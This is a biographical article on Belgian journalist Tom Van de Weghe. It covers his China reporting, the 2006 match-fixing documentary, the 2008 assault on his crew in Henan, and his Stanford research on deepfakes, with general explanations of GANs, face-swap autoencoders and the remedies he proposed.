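# Tom Van de Weghe: from foreign correspondent to deepfake researcher

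## Education and foreign reporting for VRT, to 2018

Tom Van de Weghe is a Flemish journalist at VRT, the public broadcaster of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. He reported from Beijing and then from Washington, and in 2018 he went to Stanford University in California, where he studied deepfakes, which are video, images or sound made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that people take them for real. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which is any video, image or sound that AI generates, whether or not anyone means to deceive. The programs that make deepfakes rely on machine learning, which means they learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

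The Supernova festival's speaker biography, *Tom Van de Weghe*, describes him as a geopolitical analyst for VRT NWS, the broadcaster's news department, who covers AI, disinformation and shifts in global power. Most accounts of his early career are similarly short and admiring, and probably close to what he would say of himself. Two episodes are documented more fully elsewhere: a match-fixing scandal in Belgian football in 2006 and an assault on his crew in central China in 2008.

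When JSK Fellowships announced Van de Weghe's place in 2018, it listed three master's degrees, in Slavic philology (the study of the Slavic languages and their literatures), communication studies and international politics. The Stanford programme gives working journalists ten months at the university. According to Fonds Pascal Decroos, a Flemish fund for investigative journalism, he reported from Russia and Asia before he covered the Americas, which fits his Slavic degree. The fund credited him with more than 17 years in journalism at about the time he went to Stanford, so he must have started around 2001.

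Van de Weghe's employer, VRT, has a legal duty to put information and culture first and to reach as many people as it can. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2006*, gives an average of 1.7 million viewers a day for the broadcaster's television news and current affairs that year. Van de Weghe worked for one of those programmes, *Terzake*, which gave background to the news every weekday on the channel Canvas.

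### China and the football documentary

Van de Weghe's work on China began with a €2,600 grant from Fonds Pascal Decroos in December 2003, and he first visited the country in August 2004, according to Michiels's 2026 interview with him, *Het idee dat we de Chinezen wel snel even zullen veranderen*. *Terzake* began showing the resulting four-part series on 20 September. Fonds Pascal Decroos' *Made in China* describes how Van de Weghe and the cameraman Wim D'hont travelled around for several weeks, knocking on company doors. They filmed successful Flemish entrepreneurs, a factory worker who dreamed of becoming a millionaire, the rebuilding of Beijing for the 2008 Olympics at the expense of its old neighbourhoods, and workshops that copied Samsonite and Kipling bags. Van de Weghe claimed that the Chinese worked an average of 12 hours a day, almost seven days a week, which is unlikely to have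 been true of the whole country. In the same text, the fund asked whether the West should fear the "yellow peril". Van de Weghe told Michiels in 2026 that a European sense of superiority had at first influenced his view of China, and that he had since shed most of it.

JSK Fellowships wrote that Van de Weghe received "numerous awards" in 2006 for an investigative documentary about Chinese gambling in European football, but did not name the film or the awards. The film is almost certainly the 5 February 2006 edition of *Panorama*, VRT's Sunday-evening documentary programme, which dealt with a Chinese businessman named Ye Zheyun. The broadcaster, year and subject all match, but the identification is still an inference because the press reports on the programme do not name the people who made it.

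*Belgium*, Chapman's April 2006 article in the football magazine *When Saturday Comes*, explained how the alleged scheme worked. The small Belgian clubs gave their players poor contracts and rarely paid even what they had agreed. Ye's people would look for a player with a weakness, such as gambling or drink, and give him money to share with four or five teammates willing to "take it easy". Some players refused, and lost their place in the team or had to leave the club. Ye's contacts in China then placed very large bets on the fixed result. The betting exchange Betfair noticed that about £400,000 had been bet on a match between Sint-Truiden and La Louvière in November 2005, when such a fixture normally drew £10,000 at most.

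On the day VRT broadcast the film, *Möglicher Wettskandal im belgischen Profi-Fussball*, from the Belgian German-language broadcaster BRF, reported that evidence of illegal betting on Belgian matches had apparently turned up in China. BRF's *Wettskandal* afterwards summarised the film's central allegation that a betting mafia had bought seven first-division matches in that season alone, six of them involving La Louvière. BRF added that the programme offered indications but no concrete proof. A players' agent mentioned in the film denied everything, and the Belgian football association decided to wait for the courts before punishing anyone.

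The police were already investigating before the film was broadcast, though Chapman's statement that the scandal "broke open" with the broadcast is fair as far as the public is concerned. Expatica's *Businessman held over match-fixing allegations* (2005) dates Ye's arrest in a Brussels hotel to 2 November 2005, three months before the broadcast, with €9,000 in cash and a computer in the room. (Chapman dates the arrest to December, which cannot be right, since Expatica published its report on 10 November.) The police released Ye without charge, and he disappeared.

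After the broadcast, La Louvière's coach resigned on 22 February and the club sued VRT. By mid-March, Expatica (2006) reported, an investigating judge had issued international arrest warrants for Ye and the agent, who returned to Belgium to defend himself and was taken into custody. The club's chairman and its lawyer also faced charges, according to Reuters' *Reaction to chairman Filippo Gaone and club lawyer Laurent Denis* (2006). Prosecutors eventually pursued Ye and more than thirty others for bribery and for financial constructions linked to money laundering. *De gevolgen van het ‘Ye-systeem’*, a scholarly article on the damage, treats the affair as one of the largest frauds in football. VRT's core allegations held up well enough to support a very large prosecution, although the prosecution did not settle what happened in each of the seven matches.

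The fellowship biography is the only source for the prizes. In its annual report, VRT mentioned *Panorama*'s work on the "football mafia" among its own investigations of 2006, but the football film is not in its list of well over fifty prizes and nominations for that year. The only *Panorama* prize on the list went to *Perestroika Kids*, and the prize-winning football documentary, *Heizel 1985*, was about a different subject. VRT may have left out prizes that went to a reporter personally, so the list does not disprove the awards.

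### The Beijing bureau, 2007 to 2012

In 2007 Van de Weghe moved to Beijing and opened what JSK Fellowships described as the first China bureau for Belgian television. Fonds Pascal Decroos called him the first Belgian television correspondent in Asia and dated the posting from 2007 through September 2012. VRT had sent more reporters abroad in 2006, and in 2007 it merged its radio, television and online newsrooms. The Beijing bureau likewise had one correspondent supplying stories to all three media. Van de Weghe could do much of the work himself, including research, filming and editing, and according to the fund his speciality was the mini-documentary.

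From Beijing, Van de Weghe covered much of Asia. According to JSK Fellowships, he reported on the 2008 Olympics, that year's Sichuan earthquake, unrest in Tibet, Myanmar and Thailand, and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan. Fonds Pascal Decroos also listed North Korea and Xinjiang, and grouped them with Tibet and Myanmar as "forbidden" territories, meaning that foreign reporters could enter them only with difficulty or not at all.

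He described his experiences in China during these years in *Beestig China* ("Beastly China"), which Fonds Pascal Decroos called a bestseller without giving sales figures. According to the fund's page on the follow-up, *Terug naar China*, the first book dates from about the end of his posting. He also co-wrote *Lekkel!*, about a culinary journey through Asia.

### The attack in Henan

Van de Weghe's best-documented reporting trip from the Beijing years is known in such detail because it ended in violence and a diplomatic protest. In late November 2008 he went to Henan, a province in central China, with a cameraman and an assistant to interview people with HIV and AIDS for a World AIDS Day report on 1 December. The subject was sensitive because local officials had been involved in a badly regulated scheme in the 1990s that paid people for their blood and made Henan a centre of the epidemic,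 as the Committee to Protect Journalists recalled in *CHINA* (2008). The crew formally had the right to be there, because in October 2008 China had made permanent the rules, first introduced for the Olympics, that protected foreign reporters from official interference.

*Belgian TV Crew Assaulted* (2008), published by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, gives the fullest version of the crew's account. A policeman questioned them early in the day, and two unmarked cars then followed their van. Some hours later, a group of men stopped and surrounded the van and forced the journalists to hand over a tape. The crew gave up and headed for the airport. On a dark road, their pursuers made them pull over again. Eight men reached inside to unlock the doors, dragged all three onto the road and beat them until they handed over their tapes, identity cards and belongings. "I thought they were going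 to kill us," Van de Weghe told the club. He lost 1,800 yuan from his wallet, a mobile phone, a camera and memory cards. In his report to the Chinese foreign ministry, he listed two blows to his head, one to the cameraman's face and one to the translator's chest.

In a statement circulated by IFEX, Reporters Without Borders cited a VRT spokesperson as saying that the crew had arranged to meet several organisations that cared for AIDS patients, but that the police and local authorities, apparently tipped off, had forbidden the organisations to talk. If that is right, officials were trying to stop the report before anyone touched the van.

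The next day, VRT wrote to the Chinese ambassador in Brussels to ask for an apology, compensation and a guarantee that its correspondent could work safely. On 29 November the Belgian foreign minister, Karel De Gucht, told the embassy in Beijing to seek an explanation and said he would also invite the ambassador to give one, according to FOD Buitenlandse Zaken's *Minister De Gucht vraag uitleg over geweld tegen VRT-journalist in China* (2008).

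Within days, Wang Yuejin of Henan's foreign affairs office told the state news agency Xinhua that the men who stopped the van were AIDS sufferers and township and village workers. He said that some of the patients feared for their image and demanded the tapes, Van de Weghe refused, and the two sides "got into a tussle". David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, translated the dispatch on 3 December and made clear that he did not believe it. In *Belgian journalists 'not attacked'* (2008), published in the China Daily website's section for Chinese learners of English, Wang said, "As far as we know, there was no violence involved." A local official, Dong Hongliang, said that Van de Weghe had got out of the car himself and that nobody had beaten him.

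Five weeks later, on 8 January 2009, VRT announced that it had received a handwritten letter with five signatures and a cheque for about 150 euros. "We feel guilty when we recall it," the signatories wrote. Of the money they said, "Please accept this, we are poor." The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *FCCC Notes Apology, Partial Redress For Henan Beating* (2009) reproduces VRT's statement. At a meeting in December, the Henan authorities had returned some of the tapes, but not the one with footage of the attack. The camera and the cash were never returned, and the cheque was for less than the missing cash, which was worth roughly 200 euros. Van de Weghe took the letter as a symbolic gesture that the signatories had made under pressure from higher up. VRT's editor-in-chief, Pieter Knapen, said that the Chinese foreign ministry had already guaranteed safe working conditions, and VRT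 considered the matter closed.

Accounts still differed on who had apologised. VRT referred to five local officials, while the correspondents' club wrote "five locals" when introducing the same letter. Wang told reporters the next day that villagers had written the letter to clear up a misunderstanding and that Henan officials were not involved, according to VOA's *Official*.

| Account | Date of the attack | Men at the last stop | Who they were |
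|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, November 2008 | 27 November on the page, but "two days after the attack" in the text | Eight | Village and county officials, according to locals |
| CPJ | 25 November | Eight | Not identified |
| IFEX, for Reporters Without Borders | 27 November | About a dozen | Men whom the authorities had recruited |
| Bandurski, translating Xinhua | 27 November | No number | AIDS sufferers, township and village workers |
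| China Daily | 27 November, with 28 in one sentence | Eight | Four AIDS patients and four local officials |
| Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, January 2009, with VRT's statement | 27 November | No number; five signed the letter | "Local authorities" for VRT, "thugs working with local officials" for the club |
| VOA | Not given | No number | Villagers for Wang, five officials for VRT |

The date is the easiest of these conflicts to settle, because VRT and the Henan government both put the attack on 27 November, though they agreed on almost nothing else. CPJ relied on the correspondents' club, whose page is dated 27 November and mentions headaches two days after the attack. CPJ probably got 25 November by counting back two days from the page's date.

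Eight is also the better figure for the number of men. The club and the provincial government agree on it too, since the four patients and four officials in China Daily's report add up to eight. Reporters Without Borders gave a dozen, but it described a single stop where the club described several, so its figure may include men from an earlier stop.

Wang's two statements about who was responsible are inconsistent. In December he placed four local officials at the scene, and in January he said that officials had no part in it. He may have meant only provincial officials, but the authorities were also able to give back the tapes. Locals told the crew that the gang's leader was an official called Dong. China Daily quoted a man with the same surname in the officials' defence, but the name is common and nobody has shown that they were the same person. The dispute over "villagers" and "officials"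 may be partly about wording, since someone who works for a village committee can be both, and a poor committee worker could well have signed that letter.

The evidence for the beating itself is the testimony of the three people in the van. The published lines of the apology admit that "unfortunate things happened" but do not mention blows. Still, the claim of "no violence" is very hard to reconcile with a letter of guilt, a cheque and a missing tape of the disputed moment. Time's *Reporters Beaten, Activists Detained; Is Henan a Rogue Province?* mocked the official version and saw the affair as a sign that the province was defying Beijing, whose leaders were visiting HIV patients in hospital that same week. It also doubted that Beijing would bother to discipline anyone. Van de Weghe read the letter as a sign that Beijing did apply some pressure, though no account mentions a punishment.

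### Washington and Brussels, 2012 to 2018

After Van de Weghe's Beijing posting ended in late September 2012, VRT moved him to Washington, where he ran its bureau until the end of 2016 and also covered Latin America. JSK Fellowships credited him with covering two presidential elections, Barack Obama's re-election on 6 November 2012 and Donald Trump's victory over Hillary Clinton in 2016. According to the Stanford announcement, he also interviewed both Trump and Clinton, but it does not say when, or whether he spoke with them at length or only asked a few questions on the campaign trail.

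Before the 2016 vote, Van de Weghe travelled 20,000 kilometres around the United States for *Tom in alle Staten*, his book about a polarised country approaching an election. The title is a pun, since *in alle staten* means "in all the states" and is also a Dutch idiom for being beside oneself. His biography at Fonds Pascal Decroos quotes praise for it as "a prophetic book that predicted how Trump could in fact win", but attributes the line only to "reviews", without naming a reviewer or newspaper. This is weak evidence that the book was prophetic, and the quotation credits it with explaining how Trump could win, not with forecasting that he would. Such an explanation is good reporting, and many commentators failed to provide one in 2016.

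At the end of 2016 he returned to VRT's newsroom in Brussels. Fonds Pascal Decroos lists his job there as "geopolitical risk analyst", a role that drew on his knowledge of China, the United States, Russia and North Korea. In 2018, JSK Fellowships still described him as a foreign correspondent and investigative journalist who analysed geopolitics for the broadcaster. He left for Stanford in September 2018.

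## The Stanford fellowship and the deepfake research, 2018 to 2019

Stanford began inviting journalists in 1966, hoping that access to the university would make them better at their jobs. The Knight Foundation endowed the programme in 1984, and it has since carried the name of John S. Knight, who once ran the Knight-Ridder newspaper company with his brother. According to JSK Fellowships' *About us*, its leaders dropped the sabbatical model in 2008, amid disruption in the news business, and fellows have since had to explore and test ideas for solving a problem in journalism.

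Van de Weghe's class had 17 members from seven countries. The listings site AlphaGamma advertised a stipend of $75,000 in a call for applications that closed on 4 December 2017, presumably the call for his year. Several of his classmates worked on related problems, and two of them appear in *Deceit Gets Smarter. Can Truth Keep Up?* (Béchard, 2019), an article on AI and the news in Stanford's magazine. Marina Walker Guevara, who had managed the Panama Papers investigation into offshore finance, wanted to teach computers to recognise money laundering so that they could search millions of leaked documents for it. Geraldine Moriba worked with a doctoral student whose software counted whose faces appeared in ten years of television news. Mandy Jenkins came from Storyful, a company that finds and verifies eyewitness video for newsrooms.

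### The Obama video

Van de Weghe wrote in *Six lessons from my deepfakes research at Stanford* (2019) that a fake video led him to apply to Stanford. In July 2017, at VRT's foreign desk in Brussels, he watched a clip made by researchers at the University of Washington in which a faked Barack Obama warned about the dangers of faked video. It alarmed him, and he decided to apply so that he could study the problem and perhaps contribute to a solution.

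He has probably conflated two videos. The University of Washington researchers did release a synthetic video of Obama that month, but the words were Obama's own. They had trained a neural network on hours of his weekly addresses until it could predict the shape of his mouth from the sound of his voice. They then paired the audio of a real speech with footage from another occasion, replacing his mouth in the footage with the predicted one.

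In April 2018, the comedian Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed released a video in which a fake Barack Obama, voiced by Peele, warns about fakes. "Our enemies can make it look like anyone is saying anything," he says, as transcribed in *The deepfake detective*, an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?*. Heather Bryant, writing in 2018 for Nieman Lab, Harvard's site on the future of journalism, assumed that most of her readers had already seen the video.

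Peele's video almost certainly did not prompt Van de Weghe to apply. JSK Fellowships announced the class on 30 April 2018, in a tweet that a member of the class reproduced on the blog Zombie Journalism (2018), and applications had presumably closed nearly five months earlier. The University of Washington video fits the timing, and Van de Weghe described its technique correctly, so his account of why he applied is believable. His only mistake seems to have been attributing words from Peele's video to the fake Obama in the Washington one.

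### The Deepfake Research Team

At Stanford, Van de Weghe studied AI broadly before he turned to deepfakes. He took classes, met researchers and students, and looked at how AI was affecting journalism and how newsrooms might use it. He then invited deep-learning experts, computer science students and visiting journalists to discuss deepfakes in the JSK Garage, the fellows' seminar room. The "deep" in "deepfake" comes from deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The irregular meetings grew into what Van de Weghe called a slightly more formal group, the Deepfake Research Team, which shared its work on the messaging service Slack. The group wanted to raise awareness, bring disciplines together and exchange ideas about how to stop deepfakes.

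Descriptions of his own project vary. Fonds Pascal Decroos wrote that he was researching the impact of AI and blockchain on journalism, with a focus on video forensics and authentication. A blockchain is a shared ledger that nobody can easily alter, so it could in principle record where a video came from. In a 2019 biography, the International Journalism Festival wrote that he was exploring deep learning and blockchain as ways to detect deepfakes and authenticate footage. Béchard described the project that July as instructional material for identifying deepfakes and preventing their spread, which was more modest but more obviously useful to an ordinary newsroom. Van de Weghe may have narrowed his plans as he learned how hard detection was, or he may have described different parts of the same work to different people.

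During the fellowship, Van de Weghe reported on deepfakes, brought together people who built detection tools and people who might need them, and then explained the subject to other journalists. That was reasonable work for a journalism fellow. He has no known technical paper, dataset or detection program from the year, although the group's name suggests experiments and Supernova later credited him with "pioneering research on deepfakes". Sherlock AI, the detector he talked about afterwards, came from fellow Stanford students, according to nexxworks' *Fake news is a psychological problem rather than a technological one* (2019), the write-up of a podcast interview with him. It used the same deep-learning techniques as forgers to look for anomalies in a video. In May 2019 Van de Weghe wrote that solutions to deepfakes were "still far off".

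His hosts disagreed about how serious the problem was, and some academic staff at first took him for an alarmist. Maneesh Agrawala, a professor of computer science, was developing software that alters the video of an interview to match an editor's changes to the transcript. He admitted to Béchard that people could misuse it, but he considered deepfakes a relatively minor threat because most propaganda misrepresents real pictures. Others at Stanford saw synthetic media as a gain for storytelling. Van de Weghe told Béchard that, as a journalist who looks for a balanced view, he found these opinions helpful.

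### "Six lessons" and how deepfakes are made

Van de Weghe published "Six lessons" on 29 May 2019, towards the end of his fellowship. The first lesson was that deepfakes were becoming easier to make, which he supported with figures that are now dated. He cited unnamed experts who put the number of deepfake videos online at about 10,000. A search for free deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, returned over 100 results, most of them variants of the face swap. People without the time or a powerful graphics card could order a video from sellers on YouTube for as little as $20. The price is the best evidence for his point, because anyone with $20 could buy a fake without knowing anything about machine learning, whereas the GitHub results may not all have been working programs.

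Van de Weghe traced the word "deepfakes" to December 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user of that name put celebrities' faces onto the bodies of actors in pornographic films. According to Knowable Magazine, the user started in November. The technology site Motherboard first reported on the user in December, which may explain the later date.

Van de Weghe also made the intent to deceive part of his definition. Read strictly, that awkwardly excludes a video commissioned by the Flemish socialist party sp.a, in which a fake Donald Trump told Belgians to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. The party meant to start a discussion, and the fake Trump admitted at the end that he had not really said these things. Béchard recounted that many viewers still believed the video and responded with outrage.

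To explain how the technology works, Van de Weghe described generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. He called it a cat-and-mouse game between two neural networks, the generator and the discriminator. In its basic form, training goes like this:

1. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The first images are meaningless noise.
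2. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and the generator's images, and assigns each one a probability of being real.
3. The training program knows which images are real. It adjusts the discriminator so that its probabilities move closer to the truth.
4. The program then adjusts the generator in whatever direction would have raised the discriminator's scores for the fakes.
5. The cycle starts again, usually many thousands of times, with a slightly better forger and a slightly better detective.

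Goodfellow and his colleagues put the whole contest into one expression:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here D(x) is the probability the discriminator assigns to a real image x being real, G(z) is the image the generator makes from the random numbers z, and E stands for the average over many images. The first term is high when the discriminator recognises real images, and the second is high when it recognises fakes. Training the discriminator pushes V up, and training the generator pushes it down. In theory, training ends when the fakes have the same statistical distribution as the real images. The best the discriminator can then do is assign every image a probability of one half.

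Van de Weghe's short version differs from this account in two places. He wrote that the generator produces its fakes from real images, but in the basic method only the discriminator receives those, and the generator learns about them indirectly, through the discriminator's scores. He also wrote that the process continues until the discriminator accepts the footage as real, but at the theoretical end point its judgments are no better than chance. Training often falls short of that point. The proof assumes networks of sufficient capacity and an optimally trained discriminator, and in practice training can become unstable or stop improving, according to *Deepfakes, journalism, and the work of earning trust* (2018). More important for reporters, the same essay adds that a forgery that fools one discriminator has not fooled every investigator, since others can use different evidence.

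More importantly, his explanation leaves out the autoencoder, the main design behind the early face-swap tools, which made up most of what he found on GitHub. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. To swap the faces of an actor and a politician, a programmer trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each. Because both faces share the encoder, its numbers come to describe what the faces can have in common, such as the expression, the angle of the head and the light. Each decoder learns the features particular to one person. The forger then feeds the encoder a frame of the actor and passes the numbers to the politician's decoder, which draws the politician with the actor's expression. Software blends the new face into the frame, and the process is repeated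 for the rest of the video.

None of this requires a discriminator, though some programs added one to sharpen the picture. Van de Weghe writes that a better result takes longer computation and that a powerful graphics card is crucial, which is true of both designs. His account of GANs describes the research of 2019 better than it describes the cheap tools. The picture at the top of his article came from Egor Zakharov of Samsung's AI Center in Moscow, whose team had just used adversarial training to animate a face from a few photographs.

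In 2026 diffusion models produce most such video. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a clip appears, guided by a written description, a photograph or a voice recording. Users no longer have to train a model. According to Paraschivoiu's *Telling right from wrong*, a convincing image of an event that never happened takes seconds to make and is increasingly hard to recognise as fake by eye.

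### AI and the silencing of journalists

Van de Weghe had a second interest at Stanford, which came more directly out of his years in Beijing. He was investigating how governments can use AI to watch reporters and keep them quiet. When he explained this to Béchard, he began with the attack on his crew in Henan. (In Béchard's retelling, the police did the beating and the Chinese government apologised and returned the camera equipment, which is tidier than what VRT and the correspondents' club reported at the time.)

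The argument is that beating up a foreign television crew makes headlines around the world, while automated surveillance and censorship need few people and leave no injuries to photograph. Béchard dated the change in China to 2009, when rallies in Hong Kong and deadly riots in Ürümqi brought more bad publicity and the government took back some of the freedoms it had granted for the Olympics. Automated systems then tracked journalists, reported on them to the authorities and removed articles and posts. Van de Weghe said that the cameras were already there but had no significant system behind them, and that "AI became the unifying element." He thought that with the systems China was developing by 2019, his crew would never have reached Henan, because the authorities could have stopped them from boarding the plane.

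The year 2009 seems early for much of this, unless "AI" covers any automated filter or database, and Béchard does call it a catchall term. His main example also shows little about AI. Liu Hu, a Chinese journalist who exposed an official's corruption in 2013, was later unable to buy plane tickets or property or take out a loan. Béchard presents this as a loss of "social credit", under programmes that use AI to combine data and score people's behaviour. Liu was in fact on a court blacklist of people who had failed to comply with judgments, after he lost a defamation case. His case still supports Van de Weghe's point about quiet repression, because a list of names at the ticket counter can stop a reporter from flying. Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese politics at Stanford, told Béchard that the authorities already suppressed dissent so thoroughly that AI was unlikely to add more than an incremental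 effect.

Van de Weghe's two subjects both bore on how a government might use deepfakes. It could make a journalist or dissident appear to say anything, and China had vast archives of surveillance video to work from. In April 2019 Chinese legislators discussed a ban on distorting a person's image or voice by technical means. Van de Weghe warned that a regime with such a law could label a truthful but sensitive report a deepfake and prosecute the people who made it. This is probably the most original point he made to Béchard, because the tactic requires only the law and an accusation, regardless of how good the technology is.

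Béchard credits Van de Weghe with eight years of covering China, although his Beijing posting lasted about five. Béchard may have counted from Van de Weghe's first visit in 2004. Van de Weghe stopped living in China before it built most of the face recognition and social credit systems he described, so he knew about them largely from study and from other journalists, many of whom, he said, had quit or begun to censor themselves.

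### "Visiting Research Fellow"

In November 2019, some months after the fellowship ended, nexxworks introduced Van de Weghe as a "Visiting Research Fellow at Stanford University", with no department, institute or dates. This is more likely a loose name for the JSK fellowship than a second, more academic appointment. JSK Fellowships' *Class of 2019*, the programme's own list of original titles, lists him as a "JSK Journalism Fellow".

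The interview itself supports this reading. It describes his time at Stanford raising awareness of deepfakes, which was his fellowship project, and calls him one of the first Belgians in three decades to hold the position. That is plausible for a programme that takes in fewer than twenty journalists a year, but hardly for visiting researchers at Stanford as a whole. He may have had a short further affiliation after the summer of 2019, though no Stanford unit is known to have given him one. The entry for *Staying on top of deep fakes* (2020), his talk at a European Broadcasting Union seminar in January 2020, gave VRT as his only affiliation.

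## His argument about deepfakes and trust

Van de Weghe set out his views on deepfakes most fully in a podcast interview with nexxworks, a Belgian company that organises innovation programmes for managers. The company published the highlights on 14 November 2019. He concluded that "distrust should become the basis of the way we look at online content."

He began by conceding his critics' main point, that people could fake pictures long before AI, for instance with Photoshop. Since then, he argued, fakes had become more sophisticated and harder to detect, and the tools had become so simple that almost anyone could use them. Anybody could therefore become a victim, and any clip could be fake. His example was Zao, a Chinese app that had become hugely popular that summer. The example was imperfect because Zao only put the user's face into a fixed set of film and television scenes and could not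 make a politician say anything new. But Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, made much the same argument to Knowable Magazine. He said that media manipulation had always existed, and that the threat came from giving everyone the means to make photorealistic fakes without skill or effort.

These premises have held up well, but the conclusion does not quite follow from them. Any clip could be fake, but that does not mean a given clip probably is. The roughly 10,000 deepfakes he mentioned in his May 2019 article were a tiny fraction of online video, since people were uploading about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. Anyone who disbelieved every clip that year would have been wrong almost every time. Synthetic media are far more common in 2026, so his rule makes more sense now than when he proposed it.

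### Three technical remedies

Van de Weghe discussed three ways of using technology against deepfakes. One was a provenance record, which is data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was changed. He suggested keeping the record on a blockchain and giving each segment of a video its own smart contract, a small program on the ledger that runs automatically when its conditions are met. He did not go into the details, but such a system would probably work like this:

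1. When someone films a clip, software computes a hash, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone alters the file.
2. The smart contract stores the hash on the ledger, along with the time, the place and the name of the person filming.
3. An editor who uses part of the clip registers a new hash for the edited version, with a link back to the original.
4. A viewer who distrusts the result has software recompute the hash, find it on the ledger and follow the links to the source of each piece.

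The ledger protects these entries against later tampering, but it cannot show that the first entry was true. A forger could play a deepfake on a screen, film the screen and register the recording as an original. Social media platforms also compress videos, which changes the hash, so a genuine clip may no longer match its record. Camera makers, software companies and broadcasters have mostly backed a simpler design called C2PA, which puts a signed record inside the file and needs no blockchain. A screenshot still loses that record, and a missing record proves little because plenty of genuine footage never had one.

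He also suggested using cryptography to create a "digital watermark signature", a phrase that conflates two techniques. To sign a video, a broadcaster computes its hash and combines it with a secret key. Anyone can then use a matching public key to confirm that the video came from the broadcaster and hasn't been altered since. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the picture or sound, which software can still read after the sort of compression that breaks a signature. Several large AI companies now watermark what their models generate. This helps to identify fakes made with those companies' models, but people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can often leave the watermark out. Kristin Van Damme, then a media researcher at Ghent University, told the data-centre company LCL, apparently in 2023, that such technology "will always lag behind".

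The remaining remedy was automatic detection, as in Sherlock AI, the tool his fellow students built. It has no known test results, but such detectors generally learn from labelled examples, like the discriminator in a GAN, to spot traces of forgery. According to Stanford Engineering, face swaps are relatively crude and usually leave such traces, while lip-sync fakes are harder to catch because they change a much smaller part of the image. Maneesh Agrawala, the Stanford professor who had called deepfakes a relatively minor threat, was worried enough about misuse to build a detector for lip-sync fakes with Farid and two others. It looked for mismatches between sound and mouth, such as an "m" pronounced with open lips.

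Deepfake detectors did badly in their first big public test, a Facebook competition with more than 2,100 contestants and a top prize of $500,000. The best program was right about 65% of the time, Fortune (2020) reported. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, argued that even an imperfect detector would deter less skilled forgers and save human moderators some work.

Detectors have improved, and fact-checkers now use them routinely. In October 2026, for example, a picture spread online that supposedly showed an elderly couple stripped to their underwear by robbers during protests in France. Theodosiou (2026) reported in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* that AI detection tools showed the picture was synthetic. The fact-check appeared eleven days after the protests, by which time many people had seen the picture.

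Rare fakes also make detection harder, because even an accurate detector can flag more real clips than fake ones. Suppose that one clip in a thousand is fake and that a detector is right 99% of the time on both real and fake clips. Out of a million clips, it will catch 990 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag 9,990 real clips, so about ten of every eleven clips it flags will be real. A detector like that can help a fact-checker decide what to examine, but a platform could not safely use it to delete videos automatically.

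### Confirmation bias and education

Van de Weghe did not expect any of these tools to solve the problem, because people would not use them when they most needed to. He called fake news "much more a psychological problem than it is a technological problem". Because of confirmation bias, people favour information that supports what they already believe. If a clip confirms someone's opinion of a politician, they have no reason to question it and will not look up its origin, even if they have the tools to do so. This is the strongest part of his argument, and it applies to all three remedies, except where a platform checks videos before anyone sees them.

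His answer was education. He agreed that schools should teach critical thinking, and thought they should also teach pupils about AI, including its benefits. VRT had already developed a teaching kit on AI for secondary schools.

He also wanted newsrooms to do more algorithmic accountability reporting, which investigates how automated decision systems work and whom they harm. He said people trusted algorithms too readily, even though algorithms reflect their makers, who are most often white men. He said journalists should become "some kind of algorithm detectives" and named two American newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, that had been doing this "for the past years". The Markup, however, did not start publishing until February 2020.

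As an example, he recalled a project which found that algorithms set higher bail for people of colour. He was probably thinking of ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges may consider its risk scores when deciding whom to release, but the program does not set bail. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

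The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness at once. Van de Weghe remembered the gist of the investigation correctly, but his summary omits this dispute about what counts as fair. Such reporting would also do little to stop a fake video, unless journalists investigated the algorithms platforms use to decide which videos to promote.

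He saw good uses for the same technology and preferred to call the results "synthetic media". Film companies could adapt films to other languages and make series more cheaply. Businesses could train sales staff with lifelike scenarios, or have an artificial presenter read the monthly company news. A museum in St Petersburg, Florida, had "revived" Salvador Dalí to talk to visitors. Newsrooms could correct a wrong name or figure in a recording without asking the journalist to record it again.

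The last idea seems at odds with his worries about trust, since a broadcaster that quietly changes its reporters' words gives viewers a reason to doubt its recordings. Van de Weghe did warn that such uses could "turn too dark". Broadcasters now have to decide where the limits are. In VRT's *Van AI tot gevoelige verhalen*, the broadcaster's programme ethics adviser, Ruud Hendrickx, discusses what programme makers may use AI to change in a recorded scene.

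### Was he a fearmonger?

Van de Weghe told nexxworks that the Stanford academics who at first took him for an alarmist had called him "a typical journalist fear monger". He is the only source for this and named no one, but many experts did think the danger was exaggerated. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* summarises two of their arguments in order to dispute them. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and thought the public had heard too much about them to fall for one. Tim Hwang expected detectors to improve as deepfakes multiplied, and expected the big platforms to drive deepfakes onto sites with few users. He was wrong about the platforms. EBU's *Spotlight Review #15* describes how, in 2026, a documentary by VRT's *Pano* and work by the Austrian broadcaster ORF exposed an industrial scam network that used deepfake advertisements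 on Facebook. Some of its victims had lost hundreds of thousands of euros.

Journalists seem to worry more than other specialists. Weikmann, Wouters, Tulin and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, surveyed 92 European academics, fact-checkers and journalists who work on disinformation. The journalists averaged 5.81 on a seven-point scale of agreement that people will stop believing anything they see, against 4.85 for the academics and 4.62 for the fact-checkers. Only 16 journalists took part, so their average is rough. The groups agreed on much else. Nine in ten of the experts expected AI-generated disinformation to cause confusion about what is real, and most also thought it was part of the moral panics that greet new technologies.

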